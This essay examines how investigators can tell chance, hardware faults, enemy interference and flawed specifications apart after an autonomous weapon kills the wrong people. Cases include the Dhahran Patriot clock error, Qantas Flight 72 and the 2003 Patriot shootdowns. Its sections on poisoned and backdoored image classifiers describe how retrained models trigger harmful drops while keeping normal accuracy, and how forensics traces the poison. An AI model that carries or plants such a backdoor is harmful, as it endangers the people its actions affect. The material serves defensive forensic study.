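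At Alibaba's rate, a fleet of 1,000 drones with one processor each would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one bad processor. Drone chips differ from server chips, so the true rate could be quite different. As Google's self-consistent core suggests, a bad processor may repeat its mistake and match the log perfectly if investigators rerun the decision on the drone's recovered computer. They should therefore also run the decision on a healthy machine. If the two machines disagree, the drone's hardware is probably at fault. If they agree with each other but not with the log, the cause may have been a temporary fault, such as a flipped bit or a timing conflict.

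### A hundred hours at Dhahran

Other errors are negligible at start-up but grow the longer a machine stays on. In the best-known case, from the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, checked the Army's explanation against the Patriot's code. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the radar first searched widely for anything that resembled a Scud. It then predicted where the object should appear next and looked only inside the range gate, a small window around that point. The system treated an object inside the window as a Scud and ignored anything outside it.

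The prediction depended on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimals, and the computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million, or 2⁻²⁰. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, so the error had reached

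360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts assume a missile flying at 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last shift would be about 575 meters. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because the system would lose its target after about 20 hours and this battery had run five times as long.

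A slow clock shouldn't have mattered so much, because the prediction needs only the time between two radar pulses, and an error shared by both largely cancels out. But according to *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992), programmers had written a more accurate conversion routine and had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the software needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error remained.

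That night, this could easily have passed for an ordinary failure to stop a missile. The Patriot had never defended against Scuds before the war, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether it could hit them. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against attaching external ones in case they caused a shutdown. Restarting the battery took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a test after a restart would have found nothing wrong. A plausible rival explanation also circulated. According to Orr's newsgroup post *Patriot info* (1991), Aviation Week reported in June 1991 that the Scud had been flying faster than the software allowed for.

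The error grew in proportion to the time since start-up, which bad luck would not do. Data from recorders that Israeli crews had attached to their Patriots showed that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The size of the error also followed from the code, as GAO's staff confirmed by examining the machine instructions responsible. Investigators replaying a Patriot decision would have to start the clock at 100 hours, just as the lottery investigators had to set theirs to the trigger dates.

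The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. If the window shifts by 20% in eight hours, it shifts by 50% in twenty, and at 50% the system can no longer track a Scud. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries for eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died.

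Blaming the crew for misusing the weapon seems unfair. Its designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, but the crew had no recorder and no stated limit on running time. By Skeel's account, the failure was also a coding error in the strict sense, because programmers had a better routine but didn't use it everywhere it was needed.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. After investigating for three years, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) could explain why the flight computers had accepted bad data but not what had caused the bad data.

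The computers received the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from three separate units. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), if the reading from unit 1 or 2 jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading. Unit 1 was sending bursts of false readings, and one of 50.6° arrived 1.2 seconds after another false reading. The computers accepted it, averaged it with unit 2's reading as they normally did, got 26°, and pushed the nose down.

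Every A330 and A340 had had this weakness since 1992. It had caused one such dive in 28 million flying hours, within the rate that certification guidance allowed for an event that severe. A purely statistical check would therefore have passed the software. Airbus redesigned it anyway, which was surely right, since a failure rate within the permitted limit can still come from a mistake that engineers know how to fix.

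The false readings came from unit 1's processor, which had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The unit had done the same in September 2006, when the crew received a stream of false warnings but the aircraft flew normally. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service.

After the accident, engineers tested the unit much more thoroughly. They X-rayed it, examined it under a microscope, shook it, heated it, varied its power supply and exposed it to strong radio signals. They did the radio tests before removing the covers to avoid disturbing the evidence. None of the tests reproduced the false readings, and the unit's fault memory contained no fault messages from the flight.

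An investigator who examines only the suspect machine can easily blame the first flaw they find. The engineers ran many of the same tests on another unit with the same configuration. The accident unit failed under strong radio signals, but the comparison unit failed in the same way. Both had loose shielding connections, and neither failed again after repairs. A different unit produced similar false readings in December 2008. When engineers took it apart, they found a cracked diode and a waxy residue, but neither was related to the problem.

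The best clue was which units had failed. The manufacturer had more than 8,000 in service, and ATSB investigators knew of three failures in 128 million hours of operation. Two of the three were in the same unit. If failures struck units at random, the chance of two in three occurring in the same unit would be about one in 2,700. The two affected units also had processor components from the same or adjacent manufacturing batches. The investigators concluded that a few units probably had a slight hardware weakness, which some rare event had triggered.

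The investigators considered most possible triggers unlikely, including a software bug and radio interference. They could neither establish nor rule out a particle strike. The two units lacked the error-correcting memory fitted to later ones, but it wasn't feasible to test the two units at a suitable radiation facility.

The clean bench tests could prove little, as a rough calculation shows. The average unit had run for about 16,000 hours. If the accident unit had run that long and failed twice, engineers would have had to operate it for about 5,500 hours, or nearly eight months without a break, to have an even chance of seeing a third failure. Stress testing can shorten the wait, but only if it applies the kind of stress that triggers the failure.

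Airlines could have more easily spotted a unit with repeated faults if they had kept better records. Their maintenance databases generally listed the aircraft and the type of equipment involved in a fault, but not the particular unit, so a unit's fault history could be lost when it was moved to another aircraft. Drone operators could avoid this by logging faults against the serial number of each computer as well as each drone.

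### The Boeing 737 rudder

In the first inquiry, investigators could not determine whether United Airlines Flight 585 crashed because of a malfunction or bad luck. The Boeing 737 rolled out of control near Colorado Springs on 3 March 1991 and crashed, killing all 25 people aboard. After 21 months, the NTSB reported that it had no conclusive evidence of the cause. It later wrote that the two most likely explanations had been a fault in the controls that turn the aircraft's nose left and right and an unusually severe disturbance in the air, which can form where wind crosses mountains.

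On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. In June 1996 the crew of Eastwind Flight 517 had trouble controlling their 737 as it approached Richmond, Virginia, but landed safely. Investigators could now compare three similar events, interview surviving pilots and examine an intact rudder system.

The investigators then focused on a valve that directs hydraulic fluid to move the rudder. The NTSB describes it as one slide moving inside another, which moves inside a housing. If the outer slide jammed away from its neutral position, the inner one could move past its normal range and send fluid the wrong way, so that a pilot pressing the left pedal would get right rudder.

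NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) describes tests with metal chips, air and silt in the hydraulic fluid, and with extreme temperature differences. The investigators concluded that the valve could jam without leaving any obvious mark, so finding no damage in a teardown didn't rule out a jam. Neither crashed aircraft had recorded its rudder's position, so the investigators had to infer it from computer simulations and the cockpit voice recordings, including the pilots' speech and breathing. They judged a rudder reversal to be the most likely cause of all three events. In findings that FAA (2022) reproduces, they considered it "very unlikely" that wind off the mountains had brought down Flight 585.

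*Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (NTSB, 2001) amended the report on the first crash accordingly. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody found a jammed valve in the wreckage. But a shared fault explains three similar upsets better than coincidence does, because a second such event makes a shared fault much more likely.

If the NTSB had blamed the wind in 1992, it would have had less reason to return to the case. Calling the cause undetermined kept the rudder under suspicion. But it did not protect the passengers of Flight 427, because the rudder valves stayed in service. Boeing later redesigned the valves and replaced them throughout the US fleet.

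### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, firing at ground targets at the army's training center at Lohatla. The gun on the far right stopped working, technicians repaired it, and the crew resumed firing. The gun then swung left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, gave this account to parliament (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

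Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 rounds from one barrel in under a second, but a barrel of this type of gun fires only about nine rounds a second. A later press report of his account gives eight rounds in two seconds. Counting the ammunition left in the gun would have helped to establish how many rounds it fired.

Suspicion fell early on the software. ITWeb quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company worked on upgrades to the army's air defences in the 1990s, as saying he had seen one of the guns go out of control several times during trials. Young also said he had heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against making the gun fully automatic. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman thought investigators might never find the reason if a computer error was responsible.

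The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board also learned of an earlier pin failure in another country, which the manufacturer had not reported to South Africa. The police agreed that neither software nor negligence was to blame (Engelbrecht 2008, *Software acquitted*). Young still thought someone had been negligent, because the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops that should have kept the gun from swinging outside its permitted arc.

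The mechanical explanation has better support. The crew had set the gun to manual, which clamps the barrel instead of letting it move within computerized limits, and a broken selector could have left the gun connected to its motor. A violent swing might also break a pin, so the damage to the gun that ran wild could have been an effect rather than a cause. This is less likely because the other guns had sheared pins without having run wild. But since those guns didn't run wild, a sheared pin can't be the whole explanation. Something else must have differed that day, possibly missing end-stops or a software fault.

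Outsiders couldn't check how the board had ruled out software. Its report was complete but unpublished in January 2008, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Under a later minister, an opposition party was still demanding the report's release and asking why a second set of pins had not kept the gun within its firing area (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha Report*). The trade publication Army Technology has since called the fault a design flaw. That seems reasonable because the part broke in about a fifth of the guns and the board recommended a redesign.

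### What "no fault found" is worth

The more likely a test is to expose a fault, the more a clean result should reduce suspicion of that fault. Suppose investigators of the burnt truck think there is a 20% chance that the drone had an intermittent fault, and the drone passes a test that would catch such a fault 30% of the time. The chance of a fault falls only to 15%. If the test would catch it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Investigators who report "no fault found" should therefore state how likely each test was to trigger the suspected fault. Unless that likelihood was high, they should leave the cause undetermined and not conclude that the drone made an unlucky draw.

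The weakness of this rule is that it has no natural stopping point, because someone can always propose a fault too rare for any affordable test to catch. For an unknown fault, the 30% or 95% is also a guess. Qantas could not have taken every unit out of service after one unexplained warning. The Australian investigators thought the airline had good reasons not to look further in 2006, because equipment faults are common on modern aircraft and this one had not affected the flight.

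A record of the random number can help distinguish a genuine draw from a malfunction when more bench tests can't. The recorded number will always fall in the road's share of the approved distribution after a genuine draw of "road", but only one time in ten if a fault forces the selector to return "road" whatever the number. A match is therefore ten times as probable after a genuine draw as after this kind of fault, even if the drone's computer is in pieces. A match isn't evidence against a fault in the random number generator, which could produce the wrong number before the selector uses it.

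## Finding the traces of enemy interference

Even a drone with sound hardware and a fair random draw can kill the wrong people if an enemy has interfered with it. The enemy might transmit false satellite-navigation signals, set out decoys, make an object that fools the drone's image classifier, or tamper with its software or training data. Each can leave traces but also resembles some ordinary failure.

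### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position and usually logs the loss. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal but is wrong.

If spoofing caused the deaths in the burnt truck, the drone's log would show the drone over the river, while the base's radar would show it over the road. The receiver's raw signal measurements would reveal more than its calculated position. Fake signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction, often at suspiciously similar strengths, whereas genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky. The receiver's estimate of its clock error may also jump when the fake signals take over. Many receivers discard these measurements after calculating a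 position, so the designers have to arrange in advance to save them.

Inertial sensors can help check the satellite position because they measure the drone's acceleration and rotation without using radio signals, but their errors grow with time. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant *b*, the calculated position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared puts the position off by 72 meters two minutes after takeoff. If the river and the road are 600 meters apart, this error can't explain a 600-meter disagreement between the satellite and inertial positions. On a flight of several hours, though, cheap inertial sensors can be wrong by tens of kilometers, so investigators can learn little from them about where a long-range drone went astray.

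The best independent evidence often comes from other receivers. Ships and airliners broadcast their positions, and if a dozen ships appear to jump inland in the same minute, the fault lay outside the drone. If only the drone's position jumped, a damaged antenna or signals reflected off a cliff is a better explanation. Solar storms can disturb many receivers at once, but they don't usually make them all report the same false position.

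Investigators also need to locate the transmitter, because armies jam and spoof satellite navigation to protect their own bases from drones. If the base's own equipment misled the interceptor, the interceptor's log could look the same as it would after an enemy attack.

### Decoys and objects made to fool a classifier

A weapon that fires at a decoy may be working correctly. Its log would show a confident identification and an aim point on the decoy, so investigators have to look for the decoy itself. A plywood tank leaves different debris from a real one, and earlier aerial photographs may show that it never moved. An infrared camera may have recorded a tank-shaped object with no engine heat.

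Misidentification without deliberate deception is common. A tractor or a wreck from an earlier battle can look like a tank. To show deception, investigators need evidence, such as a radar reflector inside the object, that someone built or placed it to be mistaken for a target.

Investigators can recover a decoy and still not know what it was doing. In July 2025 a Gerbera, a cheap foam-and-plywood drone that Russia often uses as a decoy against Ukrainian air defences, flew into Lithuania from Belarus. Lithuanian authorities found it four days later at a military training area, with about two kilograms of explosives on board.

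An enemy can also make an image classifier misread a real object by putting a pattern on it that a person would see as just an odd sticker. Researchers have done this with traffic signs. The weapon would have recorded the image and the wrong label, and replaying the image would give the same wrong label. A replay would also repeat an ordinary mistake caused by mud or glare, so it can't show whether an enemy interfered. Covering the suspicious pattern and running the image again isn't conclusive either, since covering part of a picture can also correct an ordinary mistake.

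If investigators recover the object that the classifier misread, they can photograph its pattern on other objects and test whether it causes the same misreading more often than ordinary markings of the same size. If it did so in 80 of 100 photographs, and ordinary markings did so in two, that would be strong evidence that someone designed the pattern to fool the classifier. Without the object, investigators have only the saved image, and heavy compression may have removed the detail that caused the misreading.

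### Telling a tampered system from a poor one

Changes made after approval are the easiest to detect, because the software's hash no longer matches that of the approved version. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, sort forensic questions about AI by whether current methods can answer them, and conclude that established techniques can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment. But a matching hash does not rule out tampering before approval. If an enemy had slipped altered pictures into the training data, the version that officials approved would already have been corrupted.

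In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) proposed ways to tell whether a system's errors are ordinary or the result of someone having built it to do harm. They imagined a delivery drone that someone had retrained to drop its parcel on a person. They tested the idea on small image classifiers, using the public image collection CIFAR-100. One class of pictures stood for the scene that should trigger a drop, such as a landing pad. They trained 30 classifiers with the proper pictures, 30 with the attacker's pictures in their place, and 30 with both.

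| Training data for the drop | Error on all classes | Error on proper drop scenes | Pictures like the attacker's that trigger a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 44% | 40% | 1% |
| Attacker's pictures replace the proper ones | 44% | 99% | 60% |
| Attacker's pictures added | 44% | 42% | 57% |

Neither kind of interference could be detected from overall accuracy. Replacement was easy to spot by testing the drop scenes separately, because the classifier no longer recognized them. Adding pictures hardly changed the results on those scenes, so investigators would have to guess what the attacker's pictures showed and test the classifier on similar ones.

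To narrow the search, the researchers ranked the possible actions by how often a set of pictures triggered each one. The drop's median rank was 4 out of 97 for pictures like the attacker's and 12 for unrelated pictures, but the ranks varied widely. The researchers also compared which internal features the pictures activated. Proper drop scenes shared about a quarter of their features with the public training pictures for a drop, while pictures like the attacker's and unrelated pictures both shared almost none. This second test is therefore useful only for pictures already known to trigger a drop.

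These classifiers were wrong 44% of the time, far too often for a weapon. A bigger limitation is that the study compares tampered classifiers with untampered ones trained on good data and, by design, leaves out engineering errors. If a careless contractor had added a batch of mislabelled pictures to the training data, the results could look just like those in the last row.

### Tracing poisoned training data

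Later researchers tried to find the altered training examples themselves. These are hard to spot by eye because an attacker can leave the labels correct and change the pictures only slightly. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, assumes the alterations are too small to be obvious to a human inspector.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one input that the model got wrong. The method sorts the training examples into two groups by how each example affects the model's internal settings, then adjusts the model so that it approximately forgets one group. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the method rules out that group as the cause and divides the remaining examples again. It stops when it can't rule out any more.

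In one set of tests, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of roughly 54%. Making the model forget a group of clean examples raised this to about 68%, because the poisoned examples then had more influence. Making it forget a poisoned group cut the probability to less than 0.02%.

The researchers tried six kinds of poisoning on image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The method is still likely to flag a few clean examples. In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures were poisoned, and the method's success rates imply that it would also have flagged about 25 clean ones. If all 25 came from one supplier, that supplier could be wrongly suspected of poisoning the data.

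The same method can help distinguish poisoning from other causes. Shan and colleagues tested it on about 2,500 wrong answers across five datasets, all caused by ordinary mistakes or one of four kinds of crafted input. The method didn't flag any of them as poisoning. It doesn't separate crafted inputs from ordinary mistakes, however, so an inquiry would still need the object or the image.

An inquiry might not get such good results with a weapon. The method needs the model, the exact input and all the training data, which a contractor may not have kept. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that the method performs less well when some classes have far more examples than others. A weapon's training data could easily have this imbalance, with thousands of pictures of trucks by day and a handful of convoys at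 night. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design a mistake so that the method traces it to an innocent supplier. They recommend keeping records of where data came from and having a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Jia and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) study models that several participants train together without sharing their data, as allied armies might. Their method gives each participant two scores, one for its influence on the wrong answer and one for its influence on a different input with the same label. An honest participant with many genuine examples of that label scores high on both, while a malicious one scores high on the first and low on the second. They report that the method accurately identified malicious participants on five public datasets. It works only if the organizer saved intermediate versions of the model and the participants' updates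 during training.

Even a successful trace doesn't establish intent. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behavior alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately. They recommend starting with ordinary documents such as audit results and version histories. For the drone, a delivery record showing that an outsider had swapped a batch of pictures would be better evidence of sabotage than anything in the classifier.

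How much investigators can conclude also depends on what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product. Its developer can compare the model with a known good copy and trace the fault to poisoned data with high confidence. The firm using it has logs but can't inspect the model's internals, and reaches a finding with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the outputs can't tell a corrupted model from corrupted inputs. Nobody has yet tested the paper's procedure on a range of real investigations. A country that buys its drones abroad would probably be in the firm's position, and would depend on the manufacturer for the strongest evidence about whether its own product was at fault.

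### The drones that strayed into Finland and Estonia

Since 2025, drones from the war in Ukraine have repeatedly come down in neighboring countries, and authorities there have had to decide whether interference was responsible. These drones aren't known to have made random choices, but the cases are still useful because route-setting errors, faults, weather and electronic interference can all leave the same wreckage in the same place.

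In August 2025, within days of a drone crashing in a field in southern Estonia, the head of the country's Internal Security Service said it might have been a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had pushed off course.

Finland took longer to investigate four drones that came down in the spring of 2026. Its police and Border Guard announced in September that the drones were Ukrainian and that nobody had aimed them at Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). They judged that strong satellite-navigation interference in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had affected the drones' navigation. All four were the same military type and carried a few kilograms of explosives.

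The investigators traced the drones' routes over the Gulf of Finland and worked with Ukrainian authorities. But the Border Guard's lead investigator said they couldn't know exactly where or how the Ukrainians had launched the drones, and that Ukraine doesn't share such information. Without the planned routes, it is hard to determine when each drone began to stray and how far it went off course. Demokraatti mentions no data from the drones' receivers. One drone exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities blew up the other three to make them safe. Unless technicians removed the flight computers first, those demolitions probably destroyed the best record of what had happened.

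The Finnish finding is plausible, but it leaves open who caused the interference, whether it was jamming or spoofing, and how much the weather contributed. The mention of weather fits jamming slightly better. A drone that has lost its satellite position can drift with the wind, and an uncorrected crosswind of 10 meters per second would carry it 36 kilometers in an hour. A spoofed drone would correct for the wind but steer by the wrong position. Investigators with the flight tracks and wind records could check which pattern fits.

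Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, was more cautious about the cause. In December 2026 he said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on its territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that he listed human or technical errors in setting routes and the effects of Russian air defences as possible causes, without choosing between them. Those effects could include electronic interference or physical damage. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia in November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia.

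Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia. Thousands had attacked nearby targets in Russia, and only 39 had crossed the border. That is decent evidence against a deliberate policy, but it does little to distinguish interference from route-setting errors. If 4,000 drones flew past, about 1% strayed. If most of them passed through interference, interference alone can't explain why those few strayed, and something else about them must have differed.

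The entries' concentration on 12 days doesn't establish the cause either. One bad route file could have misdirected several drones in the same raid, but so could one powerful transmitter. Investigators could check whether the drones that strayed shared a route file, or whether drones with different files went off course in the same place. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently, so the radar evidence is incomplete.

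One of the six drones hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March. Estonian prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing the drone's origin, because too little of it was left after the collision and explosion. They found no grounds to think that anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked Ukrainian experts whether it was a Ukrainian drone that had gone off course, but couldn't confirm it.

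In December, Herem nevertheless counted the drone that struck Auvere as Ukrainian. He was probably right, since Ukraine had attacked Russia in three waves that night and several other drones had entered Estonia. But investigators had not identified every drone on his list, and anyone using it as data on interference would need to know which ones they had.

### When the enemy arranges an unlucky draw

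An enemy who has learned the approved distribution may be able to cause harm without deceiving the weapon. The risk of one burnt truck in 500 alarms was based on alarms and trucks coinciding only by chance. If the enemy can watch the road and sends an intruder only when a truck is on it, the risk rises to one in ten.

Every draw in this case would be genuine, so the drone would still choose the road 10% of the time, and investigators who tested its random generator would find nothing wrong. They would have to compare the times of the alarms with the movements of the trucks. If a truck had been on the road at four of the 20 alarms before the fatal one, that would be suspicious, because it would happen by chance only about six times in 10,000. There could still be an innocent reason, such as raids and convoys both being more common after dark, so investigators could check how often trucks used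 the road at the same hours on nights without an alarm.

The enemy here has sent a real intruder at a well-chosen moment and given the drone no false information, so this isn't interference in the strict sense. A finding of "unlucky draw" would be accurate but would leave out why the soldiers were in danger. The case for random choice depended on the enemy trying to get past the interceptor. Probabilities that work well against that enemy may work badly against one who wants the interceptor to kill allied soldiers.

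Deception and a genuine draw can also occur together. If decoys make a small raid look large, the drone may draw fairly from the list of probabilities meant for large raids. The draw would pass every check, even though the enemy had caused the drone to use the wrong list.

### Why blaming the enemy needs positive evidence

Blaming the enemy suits nearly everyone on the side that used the weapon. The manufacturer avoids a recall, the officials who approved the weapon don't have to defend their probability estimates, and the commander can attribute soldiers' deaths to an attack instead of a mistake. In the Baltic cases, Ukraine and the countries where its drones came down all had reason to prefer Russian interference over Ukrainian error as the explanation. They may well be right, but their agreement adds little evidence that Russia interfered.

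Near a front line, merely detecting interference adds little. If someone spoofs satellite navigation around the base on 60% of nights, finding spoofing on the fatal night multiplies the odds that it caused the deaths by at most 1.7. A close match in timing is much stronger evidence. If spoofing starts about once a day at a random time, the chance that it starts in the ten seconds before the drone turns toward the road is about one in 8,600. Investigators would then need to show that the spoofing changed the drone's course, for example by rerunning the drone's recorded decisions with its true position to see whether it would have stayed over the river.

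Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that unpredictable behavior can also give an attacker plausible deniability, because the harm may look like an accident. They recommend always considering, too, that a system working faithfully may have caused the harm without any attack. Investigators of a randomized weapon have to keep both possibilities open until they find a trace that only one of them would have left. If they find none, they can report that they couldn't rule out interference, but that is true of almost any accident near a front line.

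## When the weapon did what its specification said

Suppose the investigators of the burnt truck recover the drone's records and find that it drew 0.94, a number assigned to the road. Its hardware was sound, and nobody had tampered with its navigation or software. The draw was genuine, but the investigators still have to ask whether officials should have approved a one-in-ten chance of firing above that road.

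Some of the best evidence on how to judge a weapon that followed its specification comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that two of them were allied aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence center. Patriot makes no random choices, so these cases can help investigators judge a specification but not a random draw.

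### The Tornado over Kuwait

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions, which makes it a threat to a Patriot battery. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The object was a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado, which had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

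The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

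Coalition aircraft could identify themselves with an unencrypted code, Mode 1, or an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't respond. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. Ground crew had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

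The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the codes would have made no difference.

The battery also had no data link to battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so it lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

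According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds to decide. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the time after the computer classified the target. An inquiry would need to settle this before criticizing the crew for not checking further.

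### The Hornet near Karbala

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires at a target unless a person stops it, but crews put the launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported one, and that battery's crew concluded that they were among the targets. According to US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators were "increasingly confident" because their reports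 agreed.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker searched for one and detected a Hornet instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed, and his family later sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer.

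Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference involving the radars. MIT professor Theodore Postol suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can create a "ghost" that looks like a ballistic missile. If he is right, the two batteries may have agreed only because their radars were interfering with each other, in which case their agreement was not evidence of a real missile.

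The Washington Post's article and Hawley's account disagree on a vital point, whether people decided to fire. In the article, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles on the basis of false information. In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire yet, but a step intended as a precaution led to a launch because the system was in automatic mode. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he had read documents from the inquiries, but he was writing 14 years later and plainly sympathized with the crews. Central Command may also have described the order as a launch order because it resulted in a launch.

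If Hawley is right, the launch controls did what their designers intended. Standby held the missiles back, "ready" released them, and automatic mode fired at a track the computer had classified as a ballistic missile. The flaw was in a procedure commanders had put together in less than two weeks.

### No negligence, and eight contributory factors

Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent. It blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

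The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as one of eight contributory factors. The other seven were the classification criteria, the crew's doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

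These findings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who read only Central Command's announcement might repair the Tornado's IFF and leave the criteria unchanged.

The Defense Science Board found that a heavy missile attack would require Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software. In such an attack most new tracks are hostile, and a crew that stops to check each one may be too late. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and better data sharing between air-defence systems.

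An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to trust it. In 2003, the Army sent Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

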